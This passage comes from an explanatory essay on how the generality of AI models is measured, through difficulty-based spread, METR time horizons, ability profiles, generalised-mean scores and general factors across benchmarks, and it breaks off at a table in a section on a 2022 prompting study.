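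GPT-4 did better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Under the spread formula, a system becomes less general when it starts succeeding at tasks beyond its current capability, unless it also improves on easier ones. Similarly, models with extra training gave more correct answers than raw models, but their failures corresponded less closely to what humans find difficult.

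Some of the "easy" questions were not very easy. The paper's three geography examples have difficulty scores between 92 and 100, so even the simplest geography questions may be beyond most people. Failures on three-letter anagrams are better evidence of a gap.

The kind of failure also changed. Early GPT-3 models often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, which is a form of avoidance. Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest of these models and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model trained with human ratings, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The LLaMA models showed the same trend, but less strongly. Some later models gave responses such as "I don't know", but too rarely to offset the overall decline in avoidance.

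With few exceptions, the models did not decline hard questions much more often than easy ones. If they had answered the easy questions correctly and declined the hard ones, they would have been safe to use on both. In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct. They frequently accepted wrong answers, though seldom for easy sums or many of the anagrams, which are simple to check.

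Zhou and colleagues did not test models that use external tools or more sophisticated reasoning techniques. Later studies have examined parts of their findings on newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models scored 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1 on questions with missing information, where the correct response was to decline, but did much worse on questions with an impossible premise. Newer models can therefore decline some questions that have no answer, though this is a different skill from declining a question because it is too hard.

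*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that requires success on ten closely related versions of a prompt. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, fell from 83% to 40%. The effect of wording that Zhou and colleagues observed persists, but it is much weaker in the stronger model.

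### Separate scales for different demands

A single difficulty score does not show why a model fails, because a question may be hard if it needs rare knowledge, a long chain of reasoning or just careful reading. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou et al., 2025) splits difficulty into 18 separate demands, such as attention, logical reasoning and knowledge of particular fields.

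Each demand has a rubric, a written description of what a question requires at each level from 0 to 5. A language model applies the rubrics to every question, which gives each question a demand profile. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes this profile as a list of what a fully competent solver would need to answer the question correctly. The levels are absolute, so a question that needs level 3 reasoning will still need it after stronger models appear. The team applied the rubrics to questions from many public benchmarks and called the result ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

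To measure a model's logical reasoning, the team plots the model's success rate against the level of reasoning the questions demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Questions that demand a lot of reasoning often need a lot of knowledge too, and a model may fail them for lack of knowledge, so the team has to select the questions for each curve carefully.

An ability score of this kind measures only capability. The steepness of the curve shows how consistently the model answers the less demanding questions.

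The profiles also help to predict success on individual questions. A separate program, called an assessor, learns from a model's past results how its success depends on a question's demands, then estimates the probability that the model will answer a new question correctly. In a test with 15 models and 63 tasks, the team's assessors made better predictions than programs that used the wording of the questions, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were not in the training data.

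Good predictions show that a model's failures follow a pattern, but its success need not drop in a single step as tasks get harder. A model that always failed easy spatial puzzles and always solved hard legal problems would be highly predictable but still have a serious gap. Its profile would at least show where the gap was.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon does not measure how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

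METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times. Its 2026 suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's value instead. Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

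$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. With $\beta = 1$, a model succeeds at 91% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon and 9% of tasks ten times as long.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks. METR put the horizon of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task suite.

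### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR also calculates an 80% horizon, the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed four times out of five. If the model's curve were a perfect step, its 50% and 80% horizons would be equal. In METR's formula, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is $4^{1/\beta}$, which depends only on the curve's steepness. When task length is measured on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, a larger ratio means a wider spread and therefore lower generality. METR does not use its horizons to measure generality, so the following comparison is an inference from its figures.

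*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives the first estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the figures METR published after correcting an error in March 2026. The first estimates for GPT-5 are from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The estimates for Opus 4.6 are derived from Barry's (2026) analysis in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* and use a larger set of tasks.

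| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first estimate | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, corrected | 55 min | 20 min | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, first estimate | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same steepness for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | about 5 |

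None of these curves is close to a step. Barry's analysis gives several reasons to doubt that newer models are becoming less general, although the ratios seem to show this. METR's original method penalised steep curves by mistake, which made every model's curve too shallow. Correcting this reduced Sonnet's ratio from 3.9 to 2.8. GPT-5's figures predate the correction, so its ratio is probably too high.

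A few failures on very short tasks also make the fitted curve much shallower, because METR's formula predicts almost certain success on them. Barry tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours, so the ratio between them dropped from about 10 to about 4.

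Barry treats these failures as a distortion, which is reasonable for estimating how far a model's competence reaches, but they are the failures that matter for measuring generality. A model that completes some tasks that take a person a full working day still fails a few that take minutes. Zhou and colleagues found much the same with earlier models and simpler questions. People sometimes fail easy tasks too, and Barry mentions research that puts their failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100.

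Barry also compared different curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting. The best one used the same steepness for every model, which makes each model's 50% horizon about 5 times its 80% horizon. The data therefore provide little evidence that newer models have shallower curves. Ord similarly reports that in the original trend, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days, so the ratio between them hardly changed. The curves seem to have shifted a long way towards longer tasks without changing shape much.

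On a logarithmic scale of difficulty, generality stayed the same, but in minutes the newer model would have a much wider spread. The gap between the two horizons was 35 minutes for Sonnet (using the corrected figures) and almost 11 hours for Opus 4.6.

The fitted curve can also hide the real shape of the results. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) reports that Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long and none between two and four hours. That is a much sharper drop than in METR's curve for the model, though few tasks were in that range. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (Kwa, 2026) adds that the formula cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, its fitted curve may become shallower and its 80% horizon may fall, even if it does no worse on short ones.

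### Luck and neglected kinds of task

Random failures and neglected kinds of task can produce the same gradual decline, as noted earlier. Ord proposes a simple version of random failure, in which a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake during each minute of work, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

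With this curve, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, so a model could have a ratio close to Sonnet's without being especially weak at any kind of task.

Repeated attempts can show how much of the decline is due to luck. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would have had the same result only one time in 32. Across all models and tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time. They would have expected about 60% if success depended only on the probability from the fitted curve.

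Differences between tasks account for much of the gradual decline in success. These differences may arise because human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model, rather than because some kinds of task were neglected. Barry estimates that only 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Random errors like these make the curve shallower. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that error were the same for every task, it would change both horizons by the same factor and leave their ratio unchanged.

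Difficulty also rises unevenly with time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' results and found little increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Any ratio that includes a horizon in that range may exaggerate how gradually a model's success falls as real difficulty rises.

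Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried to separate the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length from the rest of the decline. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss's analysis treated errors in the guessed human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make the second figure too low. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

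Some direct evidence suggests that the kind of task matters, even within software. When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks that involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks Opus 4.6 may be particularly good at optimisation.

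Language models' errors on medical tests can come from neglected topics or occur at random. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models got nearly everything right, but their errors clustered in questions about probability and about areas where the science was still changing. Different models gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several made no errors on one run but failed completely on another.

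### What software tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its curves only measure how completely a model covers those fields. Kwa reports that METR found fairly similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually, partly because models had trouble perceiving the screen. An older comparison by Epoch AI, a research organisation, used simple computer tasks that took people a median of 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, and the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%.

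Adding such tasks to METR's suite would change the curve considerably. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours in software and 10 minutes in computer use, and in each field it is 5 times the model's 80% horizon. If half the tasks came from each field, the combined 50% horizon would be about 85 minutes and the 80% horizon about 6 minutes, a ratio of more than 14. The same model would therefore look much less general.

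The tasks are tidier than most work, even most software work, because they are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real ones, including that none involve other autonomous agents and very few punish mistakes. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

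In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error on almost any task a computer can score, so a suite containing only such tasks probably overstates how well the model handles work that is harder to check.

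## Score profiles and correlations across many domains

A success curve can show that a model has gaps but not where they are. To find them, we need a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Each row is one model's profile, which shows its strong and weak domains. Comparing the columns shows whether models that do well on one test also do well on the others. If they do, a single number may summarise most of the differences between models. Statisticians call the dimension that number measures a general factor. Unlike a profile, a general factor describes a group of models rather than a single one.

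### A profile based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of results on human ability tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper turns the theory into ten domains that each count for 10% of the total score. It specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand using the best tests available.

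| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
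| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

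GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing new memories, so a user could not expect it to remember the plot of a film they showed it a week earlier. It also got no marks for avoiding made-up facts, which counts for 4 of the 10 retrieval points. Of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4, 10 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero.

The total depends heavily on the weights. GPT-5 has 36 of 40 points (90%) in the first four domains but 21 of 60 (35%) in the other six. A tester who cared only about written knowledge and reasoning would therefore consider it close to a well-educated adult, while one who cared mostly about memory, perception and speed would not. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth, but they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting the whole profile, because a system could score 90% in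 total and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that users often fail to notice such gaps because developers find ways around them. For example, a model that can't store memories can partly make up for this by processing a very long text at once, and a model that can't recall facts reliably can look them up in a database. The researchers say these workarounds, which they call "capability contortions", create an illusion of generality. This criticism is fair if the workaround fails, as they expect it to on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But if a model correctly answers a question about yesterday's conversation, most users won't care whether it stored the conversation or reread it.

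It is also unclear whether domains that suit people suit language models, because abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in models. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They sorted the tasks into five groups that psychologists would recognise, such as working memory and social reasoning, and tried to predict a model's score on each task from its scores on the others. Giving extra weight to tasks in the same group did not reliably improve the predictions more than using random groups of the same size. The test is weak because each group has only two or three tasks, and the groups are not the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*.

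Nobody seems to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, though OpenAI had since released several stronger models. The 57% score therefore dates from 2025, and newer models may score above zero on memory storage.

### Averages that penalise gaps

A plain average lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on one another, so a system that can't remember or perceive is not general, however good it is at mathematics. He replaces the plain average with a family of averages, called generalised means, which are stricter about low scores. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ in $n$ domains,

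$$A_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When $p = 1$, $A_p$ is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, $A_p$ approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. When $p = -1$, $A_p$ is the harmonic mean, found by averaging the reciprocals of the scores and taking the reciprocal of the result. As $p$ approaches $-\infty$, $A_p$ approaches the lowest score.

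Suppose a model scores 90 in half of the domains and 10 in the rest. Its arithmetic mean is 50. Its geometric mean is the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30. Its harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10), which is 18. For a model that scored 50 in every domain, all three means would be 50.

No single value of $p$ is obviously right, so Fourati averages over all of those between −1 and 1:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} A_p\,dp$$

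For the model with scores of 90 and 10, this gives 31.5. Fourati's results for the profiles in *A Definition of AGI* are much lower than the original totals. He starts from 58% for GPT-5, one percentage point above the published total.

| Model | $p = 1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0$ | $p = -0.5$ | $p = -1$ | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

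GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 should be zero, because its score for memory storage is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, and his results match a value of one millionth of a full score. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39, and its final score would be about 36 instead of 24. He also calculates what would happen if a future model scored 30% for memory storage and otherwise matched GPT-5. The plain average would rise by only 3 points, but by his formula the final score would more than double, to about 55%. The final score therefore depends more on whether a domain has a zero than on the rest of the profile.

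Dividing the domains more finely also lowers the score. GPT-5 earned 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know, but it missed the one point for adapting to an unstated rule. When Fourati takes a geometric mean within this domain, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if all the parts count equally. He concludes that the original scores are inflated, but the geometric mean could equally be too harsh, since a tester can usually find something that a system can't do at all and make it a separate category.

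The argument that every domain is essential is also hard to apply to people. A blind person would score close to zero for visual processing, so their geometric mean would be very low no matter how well they did in the other nine domains. A weakness limits a system on tasks that need the missing ability, but many tasks can be done without it.

Fourati points out that his scores are close to the models' results on some hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult collection of language tasks. This is weak support, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. His later scores are not as close. He gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 67% on a set of 17 benchmarks, but it solved only 31% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

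A single test can also change how models rank on the 17 benchmarks, whose results come from a Google DeepMind report. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher plain average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (about 40 against 42). Its geometric mean is lower because it scored only 3.5% on a test of finding things on a computer screen, where Sonnet scored 36.2%. Without that test, GPT-5.1 would be ahead on both averages. Ranking GPT-5.1 lower is reasonable for users who need a model to operate a computer, but not for other purposes.

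### Whether such an average measures generality

Fourati's measure combines evenness with capability. A model that scores 25 in every domain is perfectly even but gets 25, below the 31.5 for the model with scores of 90 and 10. If it improves to 60 in every domain, its overall score rises to 60, though it is no more even. One way to isolate evenness is to divide the geometric mean by the arithmetic mean. This ratio is 1 for any model with equal scores and 0.6 for the uneven one, and doubling every score leaves it unchanged. As with the difficulty-based measure, a system that is equally bad at everything would count as highly general, so the ratio also needs to be reported with a capability score.

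Scoring evenly across domains is different from succeeding at all the easier tasks. In Fourati's set of 17, GPT-5.1 scored 94% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems. His measure counts this as a severe imbalance, but under the difficulty-based measure, solving almost all the easier problems and almost none of the harder ones is close to perfect generality within mathematics.

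Equal percentages in two domains need not mean equal ability either, because one domain's test may be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by using a well-educated adult as the standard for every domain. Fourati's 17 benchmarks have no common standard, so uneven scores may only reflect differences in the tests' difficulty.

### Profiles with a similar shape

A more careful way to compare domains is to estimate how demanding a question a model can handle in each one. In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues did this for six systems from Google and OpenAI in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models rate how much each question requires each of 18 abilities, using written rubrics like those of ADeLe. They dropped two abilities because the raters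 disagreed too much about them, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because questions that require one ability often require certain others.

They then estimated each system's level on each dimension from the questions it got right. Their statistical model assumes that success on a question depends most on the ability that is weakest relative to the question's demands. One unit in the table corresponds to one level of demand on the rubrics.

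| Dimension | Average for the six systems |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.7 |
| Memory for events | 3.2 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 |
| Keeping track of objects | 0.3 |

All six systems had similarly shaped profiles, and scores varied more between dimensions than between systems. The systems were strongest in knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning and in reasoning about actions and objects. The most capable system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where its estimate was 4.25 and the next best was 2.37. The systems differed much less in knowledge and language.

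Part of this common shape may come from the rubrics. Prunty and colleagues define the levels separately for each ability and do not assume that level 3 in planning is as hard as level 3 in language. If difficult questions were rated too low on the rubric for keeping track of objects, every system would look about equally weak there. Comparing systems on a single dimension avoids this problem, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning is firmer evidence than the low average for objects. The questions were also mostly text, and hardly any required more than level 3, which makes high estimates uncertain.

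The team then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for 18 work activities, and combined their answers with the profiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for every activity. The team combined the abilities using a weighted geometric mean, which is the $p = 0$ case of Fourati's family of averages. When they varied $p$ and the weight given to the employees' priorities, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities, so the choice of average made little difference to which of these systems was best.

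### Jaggedness compared with people

Many researchers call a system's profile jagged if the system is surprisingly good at some things and surprisingly bad at others. What counts as surprising usually depends on what people find easy. Hou and colleagues compared their 54 models with people on the same kinds of task. When asked to repeat a list of nine digits, the models were right 75% of the time and people 33%. But when asked to repeat three digits backwards, the models were right 61% of the time and people 96%.

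The list of digits stayed in view, so the models' success with nine digits did not test their memory. That makes their failures at reversing three digits more striking. Another task shows the name of a colour with a label giving either the same colour or a different one, and the test-taker has to report the label. The models' accuracy fell from 93% when the two matched to 56% when they differed, while people's fell only from 98% to 93%. These were open-weight models with at most 141 billion parameters, and most answered without reasoning first, so the strongest commercial models may do much better.

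*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, by Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), measures unevenness among models. The team wrote 155 open-ended questions in areas such as physics, chemistry and neuroscience, each asking for something like a method or an experiment. A model kept proposing ideas until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one, and its score was the number of valid ideas. The team tested 30 versions of 19 models on these questions and on an earlier set about general topics.

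Scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.76, which is strong but leaves about 42% of the variance in one score unexplained by the other. Anthropic's models tended to do better on science than their general scores would predict, and OpenAI's tended to do worse. Some of the 30 versions were the same model with different amounts of reasoning, so the correlation is based on fewer than 30 independent cases.

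Mathur and colleagues also found that the number of ideas varied more from question to question for the stronger models, which they interpret as jaggedness. But the counts have no upper limit, so a model with a higher average has more room to vary. If a model had the same small chance of failing at each new idea, whatever the question, the standard deviation of its counts would be about as large as their mean. The best model averaged about 35 ideas, so its counts could vary widely even if every question were equally easy for it.

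The differences between scientific fields are more relevant to jaggedness. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of solids and liquids and less well in nanoscience. With only about 17 questions per field on average and such variable counts, some of these differences are probably due to chance. Groups of models working together produced more ideas than any single model, as one would expect if the models have different strengths.

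### What a general factor is

Scores can have a general factor even when every model's profile is uneven. Suppose one model scores 60, 40 and 20 on three tests, a second scores 70, 50 and 30, and a third scores 80, 60 and 40. Every model scores 40 points lower on the third test than on the first. But a model that does better than another on one test does better on all three by the same amount, so the correlation between any two tests is 1. If models have similar profiles but different average scores, as the six systems in the workplace study seem to, their scores will have a strong general factor.

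Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence was responsible. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden dimensions that could produce the correlations in a table of scores. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. This sum is the first component, and researchers usually report its share of the total variance. If there are $k$ tests and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, that share is

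$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

The first component would still account for 20% of the variance if five tests were unrelated, and for 90% if their average correlation were about 0.88. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that it usually accounts for 40% to 60% in studies of people.

An early analysis of language models, by Burnell and colleagues in 2023, found three factors instead of one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they used the results of 29 models on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance the tests shared. It correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two factors, and at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

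Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance, along with a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. The benchmarks' average loading on the general factor, meaning their correlation with it, was 0.81. Ilić and Gignac thought "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the benchmarks measured, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems.

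Analyses from 2026 differ widely on how much of the variance in models' scores a single factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports 75% for 156 models, and Krakauer reports 90%. Hou and colleagues found two dimensions. The first explains only 39% of the variance and is closely related to model size.

| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
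|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | HELM benchmarks | 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% |

The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover school and university subjects, mathematics and programming, areas that developers try to improve in every new model. Hou and colleagues took their tasks from psychology experiments designed to study separate abilities, such as resisting distraction. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly concludes from its own 75% that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

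### Why a general factor describes a group of models

The strength of a general factor depends on which models are tested. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on both a language test and a mathematics test. The correlation between the tests is 1. Adding a specialist that scores 90 for language and 10 for mathematics lowers it to 0.22, and adding four copies of the specialist instead of one lowers it to −0.23. The correlation changes even though the first four models don't, so it isn't a property of any of them.

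Adding models can also create a factor. Suppose four models take two tests and score 40 and 40, 40 and 60, 60 and 40, and 60 and 60. Their scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Adding an old model that scores 10 on both tests and a new model that scores 90 on both raises the correlation to 0.89. Adding five old models and five new models with these same scores would raise it to 0.98.

Real tables of language model scores have this problem. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything, which raises the correlations. Models also share training data, and developers try to improve their results on well-known benchmarks. Any of these could produce a common factor without a common mechanism inside the models. Hou and colleagues reduce the effect of near-copies by averaging the scores of models within each of 23 families, and still find two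 dimensions.

Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks separately for three periods to see whether the general factor was changing. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards. He suggests that the factor weakened as developers began to release models specialised in long chains of reasoning. This may be true, but four models are far too few to show it. With a sample of four, the first component would account for around 60% of the variance on average even if the four tests were unrelated. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

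A weaker general factor would not necessarily mean that models are less general. If every model scored between 95% and 100% on every test, the remaining differences might be mostly chance, and the factor could disappear even though every model was extremely broad. A factor can also be very strong when all the models have the same gap. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories. If every model in a table did so, the scores in that column would not vary, and the column would drop out of the analysis.

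If a general factor is strong, a model's scores on a few tests help predict its scores on tests it hasn't taken, whether or not the factor corresponds to anything inside the model. This is useful to anyone who can't run every test. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 across the eight benchmarks with enough data. At that level, one score accounts for about 67% of the variance in another, and predicting from it gives a typical error a little over 40% smaller than guessing the average.

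However, the prediction is reliable only for similar models and similar tests. In the same data, scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge. The prediction could also fail for a new model with an unusual score profile, and testers most need accurate predictions for such models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, relies on the same regularity. It combines a model's benchmark results into a single number that can be compared across models from different years. GPT-4 scores 126.2, and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 162.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scores 161.7. The margins of error for the two recent models overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't clearly rank one above the other, but one could still be much better at a particular kind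 of work.

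## The 2022 experiment with people writing their own prompts

The evidence so far comes mainly from tests in which researchers chose the questions and wrote the instructions. A general-purpose model also has to work for people who bring their own tasks and describe them in their own words. Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022) studied this with GPT-3 in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?* They timed volunteers who wrote prompts for everyday tasks and compared them with volunteers who did the same tasks without the model. They concluded that models like GPT-3 had only a limited understanding of people's commands and were "far from becoming general-purpose systems in the wild", that is, in direct use by ordinary people.

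### Selected tasks and tuned prompts

A prompt is text that a user gives a language model to continue. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) explains why prompts could turn a text predictor into a general tool. A good predictor will continue "The Italian translation of 'The cats saw the dogs.' is:" with a valid Italian sentence. By the same logic, it could do any task for which there is a prompt whose most likely continuation is the finished work. But the user has to find that prompt, and a good predictor still might not do the task well.

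Casares and colleagues thought that prompting might be the closest thing to a general-purpose system in the history of AI, because digital assistants of the time could only carry out a fixed list of tasks. But they criticized the way researchers usually tested it, which was to select the tasks themselves, use the best prompt they could find for each, and give credit for a correct answer even if nonsense followed it. Such results show what a model can do for an expert who concentrates on one task, but are much less informative about what it can do for someone who needs help with many tasks and writes a single prompt for each.

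Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had already measured part of this problem in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. They tested nine models on 41 types of fact, such as where a person was born, with up to 16 wordings for each type. Researchers usually chose the wording that did best on a large number of extra examples, which an ordinary user does not have. When Perez and colleagues chose the wording using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than with the best wording. For the largest GPT-3 model, their main method found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice.

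### The cost of a task with and without a model

Casares and colleagues compare two costs. The unassisted cost is the effort a person puts into a task plus the loss of quality in the result. The assisted cost also adds effort and loss of quality, but the effort has four parts. The table's examples come from their discussion of simple addition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
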